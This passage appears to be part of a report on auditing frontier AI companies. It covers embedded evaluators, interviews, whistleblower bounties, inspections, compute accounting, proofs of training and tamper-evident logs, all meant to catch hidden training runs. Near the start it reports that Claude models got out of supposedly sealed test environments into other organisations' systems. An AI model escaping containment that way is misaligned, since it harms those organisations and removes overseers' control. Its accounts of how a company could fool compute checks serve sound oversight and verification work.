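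Outside reviewers had worked from company evidence before the attack. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company supplied internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. All three kinds of evidence came from Anthropic, so a false story agreed on inside the company could have appeared in all of them.

In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents in which AI agents act against human intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the proposal calls for reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR has since begun investigating cases in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations'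 systems.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Evaluators usually assess models and safety practices without giving a formal audit opinion, so embedding them is a step towards AAL-3 rather than an AAL-3 audit.

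Six days later, an industry group of evaluators published five conditions for credible embedding. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Miles Brundage and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for:

- evaluators whom the company doesn't own or govern, who have no other significant business with it, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings
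- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, who are free to say where they disagree
- openness about methods, access and findings, with direct communication to the company's board and only limited, temporary redactions
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff

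The last condition resembles AAL-3 but differs from it if the company is lying to its own safety staff. The signatories define an evaluator's access by comparison with that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments. If executives have hidden the thirteenth run from those employees, an evaluator with identical access won't see it either. AAL-3 auditors aren't limited to what the safety team knows, and they also do compute accounting, which none of the five conditions includes.

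The forum's payment rule is weaker too. An evaluator could take a fee from the company as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, whereas someone other than the company must pay for an AAL-3 audit. The forum's signatories spell out a protection against retaliation that the AAL-3 sketch only implies. Brundage and colleagues separately ask lawmakers to protect auditors who act in good faith. Without such protection, an auditor who finds something embarrassing may have to weigh publishing it against the risk of years in court.

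### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture also sells Anthropic's AI tools to businesses through a joint group, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. The arrangement appears to conflict with the forum's condition on other commercial business.

In the following weeks, the companies and the evaluators argued over publication. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The negotiators also discussed having company employees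 observe the embedded teams to prevent leaks. That would help a dishonest company, because employees who see which files an auditor opens learn what the auditor suspects.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the access is meant to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and evaluators' understanding. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

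Auditors still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The last exclusion matters most for detecting deception. The compute needed to train a model depends partly on its size and design, so an auditor who doesn't know the design will find it harder to judge whether a declared run used all the chips the company assigned to it.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR will look for models that act against their developers' intentions, and METR will also test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help with monitoring and debugging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks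 much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it, so the public will learn least about the systems that only OpenAI uses. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

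| | AAL-3 | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and systems | All models, including weights | Same as senior risk staff | Roughly the same as risk staff | Selected models and records |
| Staff and messages | All relevant staff; safety messages as people write them | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Employee-like access | Mainly pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
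| Off limits | Nothing without a reason | Data of customers and other third parties | Customer data, legal advice, model design | Anything OpenAI doesn't approve |
| Time | Several years | Not specified | Began October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo |
| Payment | From someone other than the company | Never dependent on findings | METR says it takes no fees from AI companies, but some free computing | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing |
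| Full findings | An outside oversight body | The board, and the public after limited redactions | METR publishes; narrow redactions | Redacted reports; Transluce's full report goes to a board committee |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3. It still depends on Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic chose the evaluator. An evaluator that publishes something damaging can lose its role, and no law requires the company to find another.

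Companies can also limit an evaluation by giving evaluators too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' biological capabilities, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to the forum's standard, at least 20 are often necessary. California's governor has asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced companies.

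### Interviews

An auditor learns most from employees whom the company didn't choose. A company that wants to mislead the auditor will offer articulate managers who know the official account, while a junior engineer may casually mention an undisclosed project. The auditor should therefore pick people from the full staff directory, talk to them alone, and question several of them on the same day, before they can coordinate their answers. Open questions such as "What did your team work on in March?" are harder to rehearse for than questions about a particular document.

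OpenAI's pilot programs limit what assessors can learn from employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

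Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets a dishonest company keep testimony out of a report when the employee is the only source.

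In October, before the pilots began, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Such fear would make interviews with staff less useful even if OpenAI's account of the firings is right.

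### Whistleblowers

In accounting, tips uncover far more fraud than audits do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covers 1,921 cases from around the world. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, internal audits 14 per cent and external audits 3 per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees. The cases include only frauds that somebody discovered, and most were thefts from an employer rather than deception by its leaders. Leaders can punish an informant more easily than a thieving clerk can, so tips may work less well against the deception that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch.

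A bounty can offset part of that risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above one million dollars. The rewards that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-4 could also give auditors leads. An employee who reports a hidden training run could give the auditor a date and the name of a computing cluster to check against the records, and this check would usually expose a false tip too.

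How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden run and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is then 64 per cent. A bounty that doubled each person's chance to 10 per cent would raise this to 88 per cent. If only two people know, the same bounty raises it from about 10 to 19 per cent. Bounties therefore make large conspiracies risky but do less against a small group of executives. As AI agents take over more engineering work, fewer people may need to know about a run.

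The law gives whistleblowers some protection but little money. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The California law doesn't list private evaluators, so an employee who reports to an embedded auditor can't count on the same protection. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

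The California law sets fines of up to one million dollars per violation and doesn't create a bounty for whistleblowers. Even a bounty of 30 per cent of the largest fine would be only 300,000 dollars, and an employee of a frontier company may hold shares worth far more. A reward large enough to influence that employee would need funding from a source other than the fines.

### Unannounced inspections

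An unannounced inspection works if hiding the evidence takes longer than the inspector takes to arrive. An engineer can stop a program in seconds and delete files in minutes, so even an hour's notice may be too much for evidence stored on a computer. But moving thousands of chips out of a building takes days or weeks, so inspectors who give a day's notice can still count machines, compare them with the company's list, read the electricity meter and question whoever is on shift.

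Inspectors also need to choose sites unpredictably. Suppose a company has 12 datacentres and runs a forbidden project in one of them for three months. If inspectors visit one randomly chosen site each month, they have about a 23 per cent chance of visiting the right one while the project is running. With three sites a month, the chance is 58 per cent. They must then recognise the project, which is difficult if its machines look the same as those next to them, so auditors also need automated monitoring devices and compute records. Inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about, though a whistleblower might give them the address.

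The company can gain time by checking inspectors at the entrance. It has a legitimate reason to do so, since a datacentre may hold customers' data and the weights of its best models. Arms treaty inspectors meet the same objection at military sites. The auditor and the company should therefore agree beforehand on how quickly the company must admit inspectors, who may escort them and what counts as a refusal. An embedded auditor who already has a badge can avoid this delay by entering a room without announcing a visit.

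Auditors also have to protect the information they take from companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive. An auditor who holds several companies' secrets would be a more attractive target, so companies will have some reason to resist letting auditors copy their information.

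### Several audit teams

AAL-4 relies on several teams because any one of them may fail. If a company is hiding something and three teams working independently each have a 30 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a shared blind spot that makes every team miss the deception, and that the teams otherwise fail independently. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027, or about 12 per cent, more than four times the 2.7 per cent for fully independent teams. Hiring more teams hardly helps, because the figure can't fall below 10 per cent however many there are. Halving the chance of a shared blind spot would bring it under 8 per cent with the same three teams.

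Blind spots can come from the evidence, the tools or the people involved. If every team reads the same company log, one false entry can mislead them all. The Hugging Face investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis, and if several teams used the same model for this, they would probably overlook the same things. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also houses some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

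OpenAI's four assessors don't provide four independent checks either, because OpenAI has given most of them different things to examine. Apollo's and METR's work partly overlaps, but only Transluce is assigned to review OpenAI's post-training tests. Cutting a 30 per cent chance of missing a problem there to 2.7 per cent would require two more teams to review the same tests, each with its own tools and source of evidence.

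## Accounting for computing power to find hidden training runs

A company's chips can give an auditor evidence that the company didn't write. A company can delete files, coach its staff and leave a model off a list, but it can't train a large model without using thousands of specialised chips for weeks. If the auditor knows how many chips the company has and how much chip time each declared job took, the remaining time is the most that undeclared work could have used. The auditor can calculate this limit without knowing what the hidden work was, or whether there was any.

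Interviews and documents can reveal that something is missing, but they rarely establish the maximum amount. Companies find it hard to get and run AI chips without leaving traces elsewhere, because only a few firms make the chips and the chips use a lot of electricity.

Brundage and colleagues combine compute accounting with whistleblower bounties and proof of training to limit both the computing power that nobody can account for and the number of models whose origin nobody can check. At the lower assurance levels, they expect auditors to take claims about compute on trust.

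### Adding up the chip time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the outside checker two jobs, which are to confirm that declarations of compute use are accurate and to rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden datacentres. For the known datacentres, the work starts with a count.

Inspectors visit each site and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they also set up security cameras so that nobody can move the counted chips unnoticed. This needs physical access but no new technology, so inspectors could start immediately.

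The auditor then traces who has held each chip since it left the factory. If the manufacturer's records show that it sold the company 104,000 chips and the inspectors find 100,000, the company has to account for the other 4,000. It may have resold them, returned them as faulty or put them in storage. A company could list a chip as scrapped while running it in another building, so the auditor should ask to see the scrap. Chips that the company rents from a cloud provider won't be in its own buildings, so the auditor has to look for them in the provider's bills.

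The developer logs every job, recording which chips ran it, when, with what code and data, and which saved models it started from and produced. The auditor re-runs some of the jobs to check the entries, then adds up the computing used by all of them. In the final test described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer that claims never to have trained a model above a certain size must show that none of its verified jobs contributed to such a run, and that the computing those jobs used adds up to the total capacity of its datacentres.

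This accounting is difficult because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and never reach their rated speed. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful work. If a company gets 35 per cent utilisation but tells the auditor it gets 30, every declared job seems to need a sixth more chip time than it does. About 14 per cent of the declared time is then free for other work, although the log accounts for every hour. On 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 14,000 chips working full time.

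An auditor can expose this trick by timing re-runs on the same kind of hardware, but only with access to the model's design, which Anthropic doesn't give METR. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

Repeated work causes a similar difficulty. A company could log the same long safety test twice, run it once, and use the second slot for hidden training. When the auditor re-runs the test, the results will match both entries. The auditor can't simply reject repeated entries, because honest companies also repeat work, for example after a crash. Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for compute when operations are duplicated.

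### Re-running a sample

Repeating all of a frontier company's work would take roughly as much compute as the company itself has, so auditors have to pick jobs at random. If a share *f* of the logged jobs is false and the auditor re-runs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false job is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The reasoning is the same as for the 60 safety-test records earlier. If 1 per cent of the jobs are false, 300 re-runs catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If 0.1 per cent are false, they do so only 26 per cent of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 re-runs for 95 per cent. These figures hold if the log is much longer than the sample and re-running a false job always exposes it. The company must also hand over the log before the auditor chooses which jobs to re-run, since otherwise it could make sure that those entries were true.

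The formula counts every job equally, although one job can use thousands of times more compute than another. A company could disguise a large hidden run as one of 100,000 logged jobs, and a sample of 300 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The auditor can instead draw random hours of chip time and re-run whatever the log lists for that chip in that hour. If the disguised run took 2 per cent of all chip time, about 150 draws would catch it 95 per cent of the time.

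The re-runs may take fairly little computing power because the auditor can repeat a short stretch of a long job. If each check occupies 1,000 chips for ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours. Finding somewhere to run them is harder. The company won't want its code and data on the auditor's machines, and the auditor can't trust the company's machines. Scher and Thiergart would use a datacentre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

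Re-running a sample of logged jobs tests whether those entries are accurate, but no sample, however large, can include a job that the company never logged. To find missing entries, auditors have to look at the chip time that the logged jobs don't account for.

### Re-runs that don't match exactly

Developers usually start training from random weights, and according to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs that follow the same procedure from different starting weights end in different but equally valid models. An auditor therefore can't expect to get an identical model by repeating a whole run. The auditor can instead start from a saved state and repeat a few steps with the same data in the same order, which should give the same result apart from small rounding differences. These arise because chips store a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which they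 add the numbers. That order can vary between runs and between types of chip.

Engineers can force chips to work in a fixed order. But according to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed, and techniques that make runs more repeatable can raise costs or change how the training works. The OVIG method compares gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights at each step, and allows for differences that arise between machines even when the developer is honest.

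If an auditor sets the tolerance too tight, the check will reject honest jobs, but a loose tolerance lets the company make small changes undetected. False alarms are a bigger problem when cheating is rare. If one job in 1,000 is false, and the check wrongly rejects one honest job in 1,000, an auditor who re-runs 3,000 jobs should expect about three real hits and three false alarms, and would have to investigate all six to tell which were which.

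### Proof of learning and proof of training

Re-running is easier if the developer prepares for it during training. In proof of learning, a method published in 2021, the developer records which data it used at each step and regularly saves the state of the model. A verifier can later start from one saved state, repeat the steps that follow and check whether they lead to the next saved state. This requires storage from the developer and computing power from the verifier. Researchers later showed how to forge the records that early schemes relied on. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running an open problem.

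Some proofs of training can be checked without re-running the training. They use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information in it. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of its data and starting weights, called a commitment, so that it can't swap them later. It then proves that running the declared training on those inputs produces the finished model.

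An auditor can check such a proof in seconds, but the developer needs far longer to make it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports times for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to an existing model and leaves the rest fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a datacentre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a three-month run on 10,000 chips, making the proof in three months would take 10 million chips. Full training is slow to prove even for small networks. An earlier system took about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

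Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the committed model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't grow with the length of the training run. An auditor could use the method to check how often a secret model refuses dangerous requests. But the developer chooses which model to commit, and the proof doesn't show how the developer trained that model or whether the developer has another version.

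In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report what seems to be the largest test so far of a practical proof of training. Their system takes a compact fingerprint of the weights after every training step, links the fingerprints in a chain and re-runs a random 1 per cent of the steps while training continues. They designed the fingerprint so that a developer couldn't evade it by altering only a few weights. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent. It was almost certain to catch undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

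Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown on two chips, while frontier companies train on tens of thousands. Their fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic researchers, for whom they mainly built the system, but a frontier company has more skill and more reason to break it.

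Even a flawless proof of how a developer trained a model covers only the run it describes. A developer that declared twelve models and hid a thirteenth training run could honestly prove how it made all twelve without revealing the thirteenth.

### Checking the log against the power supply

Unlogged jobs still use electricity. During training, the chips work through a step together and then exchange results, so a datacentre's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm in readings from a site-wide power meter. In simulations where the operator claimed only to be running finished models and made no attempt to hide the training, the method found at least 96 per cent of training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

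They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model equally well. However, the simulated operator had declared no training. A frontier company trains models openly most of the time, and a hidden run alongside a declared one is probably harder to spot.

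Auditors can also measure the current flowing into individual chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded about 23 hours of current from a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip. A monitor that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording the permitted work, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of what the chip was doing during that recording.

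These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be hard to classify a determined government's computing from its power use. But they come from a simulation and one day of recordings, and a working frontier datacentre could be much messier.

### What an unexplained 2 per cent could hide

If all these checks work well, an auditor might be able to explain 98 per cent of the chip time at a company with 100,000 chips over 90 days. The other 2 per cent is equivalent to 2,000 chips working for the whole period. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, and that utilisation is 35 per cent. Since 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, the hidden work could amount to:

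2,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is roughly a quarter of the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement from a real audit. The calculation also assumes that the company can pool all the unexplained time into one run without losing efficiency. It would achieve less if it had to scatter the work among odd hours and machines. But many newer chips are faster than the H100, and 2 per cent of a fleet of those would hide more computation. The unexplained time might also fall all at once, since 2 per cent of 90 days equals 43 hours of work by the entire fleet.

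Whether a gap of this size is acceptable depends on the size of training run the auditor has to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above limits of between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. With 2 per cent unexplained, the auditor could rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations within the 90 days but not one of 10^24. A company could also spread a run over several audit periods. Over a year, the same 2 per cent comes to about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4. Auditors therefore need to add up unexplained time across periods.

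### Chips and sites that nobody declared

All these sums leave out chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret datacentres, partly because so few firms supply the chips. One company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and only three companies make their high-speed memory.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require chip makers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. According to the paper, even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through channels that left records. It also suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a datacentre, since smelters already have huge power supplies.

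Existing records leave large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Under the assumptions used above, a million H100s gathered in secret could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, more than any of the proposed limits. One owner is unlikely to have all the untraced chips, but the records can't rule out smaller hoards.

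Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for the largest sites, has located the buildings that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites can find a datacentre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They don't rule out that a determined owner could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

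Unlike a government, a private auditor can't order flights over a suspicious building or force a chip maker to disclose its records. But it can follow the developer's payments and ask suppliers and cloud providers to confirm what they sold to the developer, much as financial auditors check with a company's customers. If chips rent for 2 dollars an hour, 2,000 of them for 90 days would cost about 8.6 million dollars. That is easy to see in a small company's accounts but easy to miss among a large company's cloud bills. It would be even harder to find if a friendly company lent the chips for free.

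### A shrinking footprint

Companies no longer need to keep all the chips for a large run in one building. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together over ordinary network links. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each, a size satellites tend to miss, could match the GPT-4 estimate in about 70 days, though the slow links between them would probably reduce utilisation and make the run take longer. An auditor who examined only one of these sites might find nothing large enough to count as a breach.

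One countermeasure is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's replies but not the much larger streams of data that chips exchange during training. This would prevent the groups from combining efficiently for a large run, so auditors could worry less about those chips. Under the same assumptions, a single group could still do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, which is more than the 10^23 above which the draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model.

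Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a 90-day run that takes 2,000 chips today would take about 74 chips three years later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as runs get smaller, since inspectors can still monitor known chips one by one. Auditors would need to tighten their limits regularly to keep catching equally dangerous runs.

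### How small a run could AAL-4 auditors catch?

At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch "even relatively small hidden training runs", but they don't define "small". The table shows what runs of several sizes would mean at a company with 100,000 chips, assuming the same speed and utilisation as before.

| Hidden work | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of the company's chip time |
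|---|---|---|---|
| A run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 7,700 | 7.7% |
| The 2 per cent remainder | 5 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 2% |
| The draft treaty's limit for a training run | 10^24 | About 370 | 0.37% |
| The draft treaty's limit for further training | 10^23 | About 37 | 0.037% |
| Further training on 100 chips for one day | 3 × 10^21 | About 1 | 0.001% |

If "relatively small" means a few thousand chips for three months, compute accounting might be enough. But Baker and colleagues studied verification for thousands of chips over several months, and they think that even at that scale, states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

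To catch a hidden run of 10^24 operations, auditors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of a company's chip time. Even an honest company would probably struggle to help them do this, because chips break down, sit idle between jobs and run short tests that engineers forget to record. An auditor who treated every 0.4 per cent gap as deception would regularly accuse honest companies.

The hidden thirteenth run could be as small as the run in the last row. If the company never logged it, the chip time it used would look like ordinary gaps. If the company disguised it as another job, the auditor would need around 270,000 random draws of chip time for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Compute accounting could therefore support the example conclusion for AAL-3 but not the one for AAL-4, which covers further training. For the AAL-4 conclusion, auditors would need either an informant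 or a trustworthy record of what every chip ran.

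## Hardware attestation and records that show tampering

A record of what every chip ran helps against a dishonest company only if the entries are accurate when written and nobody can change them later without the auditor noticing. Attestation, a signed report in which a chip lists its software, helps make the entries accurate, and tamper-evident logs help auditors detect later changes. Brundage and colleagues want both at AAL-4, where the example conclusion begins "Hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm compliance".

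### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign reports and that should never leave it. The manufacturer also certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures but not to forge them. Together, the private key and the small amount of fixed code that runs first form the chip's root of trust. Everyone who relies on the reports has to trust this root, because nothing beneath it can check it.

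The rest takes four steps:

1. When the machine starts, the fixed code measures the first program before running it. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. The first program then measures the next one before running it, and so on.
2. The auditor sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
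3. The chip puts the fingerprints and the random number into a report and signs it with the private key.
4. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the right one, and that the fingerprints match a list of approved software.

These checks would catch the engineer in the earlier example who alters the program that reports chip use. The altered program has a different fingerprint, which it can't hide because the machine took the fingerprint before the program started. The random number stops the engineer from sending an old report made while the genuine program was running. The auditor doesn't need to trust the rest of the server, which can't read the private key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for such signed reports from the chips that handle protected model weights.

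*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the auditor also needs an up-to-date list of approved software and has to trust the chip maker's systems. If the list still includes an old version with a known flaw, a company can run that version and pass every check.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip started with approved software, but not that the software is safe. The same approved training program can produce a model that refuses dangerous requests or one that answers them, depending on the training data.

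Attestation has also traditionally covered a machine's state when it starts, rather than what it does afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to extend it to behaviour, by attesting whether an AI agent's actions stay within its assigned job. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes tools for attesting training that the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys sign a record of the first software to load, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data that the machine loads for training, so an auditor with the full logs can check what went into the model. But the developer could still train another model without these tools.

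The reports also cannot rule out other machines, such as chips the company rents in secret. The auditor can partly check for these by comparing the reports with the inspectors' count. If inspectors counted 100,000 chips and only 99,900 report, the auditor knows to look for the other 100.

The company may say that the silent chips are broken, and some always will be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates from Meta's published training records that a chip fails unexpectedly about once in 50,000 hours of use, which would mean about 48 failures a day among 100,000 chips. A restart probably fixes many of these, but the auditor would still need to see the chips that stay silent.

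### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses the same kind of fingerprint to reveal later changes to its entries. The logging software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it. The company regularly sends the latest fingerprint, also called a digest, to an outsider who keeps it.

Suppose a developer logs the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refused in each of four weekly tests: 99, 97, 62 and 98. After each test, the developer updates a toy fingerprint, which starts at 0, by multiplying it by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits. The developer deposits the final fingerprint, 242, with the auditor. Later, a manager changes the third result from 62 to 96.

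| Week | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Entry after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 099 | 99 | 099 |
| 2 | 97 | 790 | 97 | 790 |
| 3 | 62 | 592 | 96 | 626 |
| 4 | 98 | 242 | 98 | 480 |

When the auditor recomputes the chain from the log, the result is 480 instead of 242, so someone has changed the log. If the developer had deposited a fingerprint every week, the auditor would also see that the mismatch starts in week 3.

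The manager could recompute all the fingerprints in a second, so the chain exposes the tampering only when checked against the copy outside the company. The toy rule is also easy to cheat, since changing the fourth entry to 860 would bring the final fingerprint back to 242. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly shown a way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. AAL-4 auditors take well-studied cryptography like this on trust.

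A match with the deposited fingerprint proves that the log hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that its entries were true. If the manager had entered 96 in the first place, the fingerprints would always have matched, and if engineers never log the thirteenth run, there is no entry to alter. Weekly deposits also give someone up to a week to rewrite an entry undetected, while an automatic deposit every minute leaves almost no time.

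A company can deposit fingerprints of its log entries without revealing what they say, as long as it adds a random value to short entries. Otherwise an outsider could work out a refusal rate by fingerprinting every whole number from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. Because the company deposits only fingerprints, it alone holds the original entries. If it deletes one, the auditor will know that something is missing but won't be able to recover it, and will have to treat the loss much like an unjustified refusal of access.

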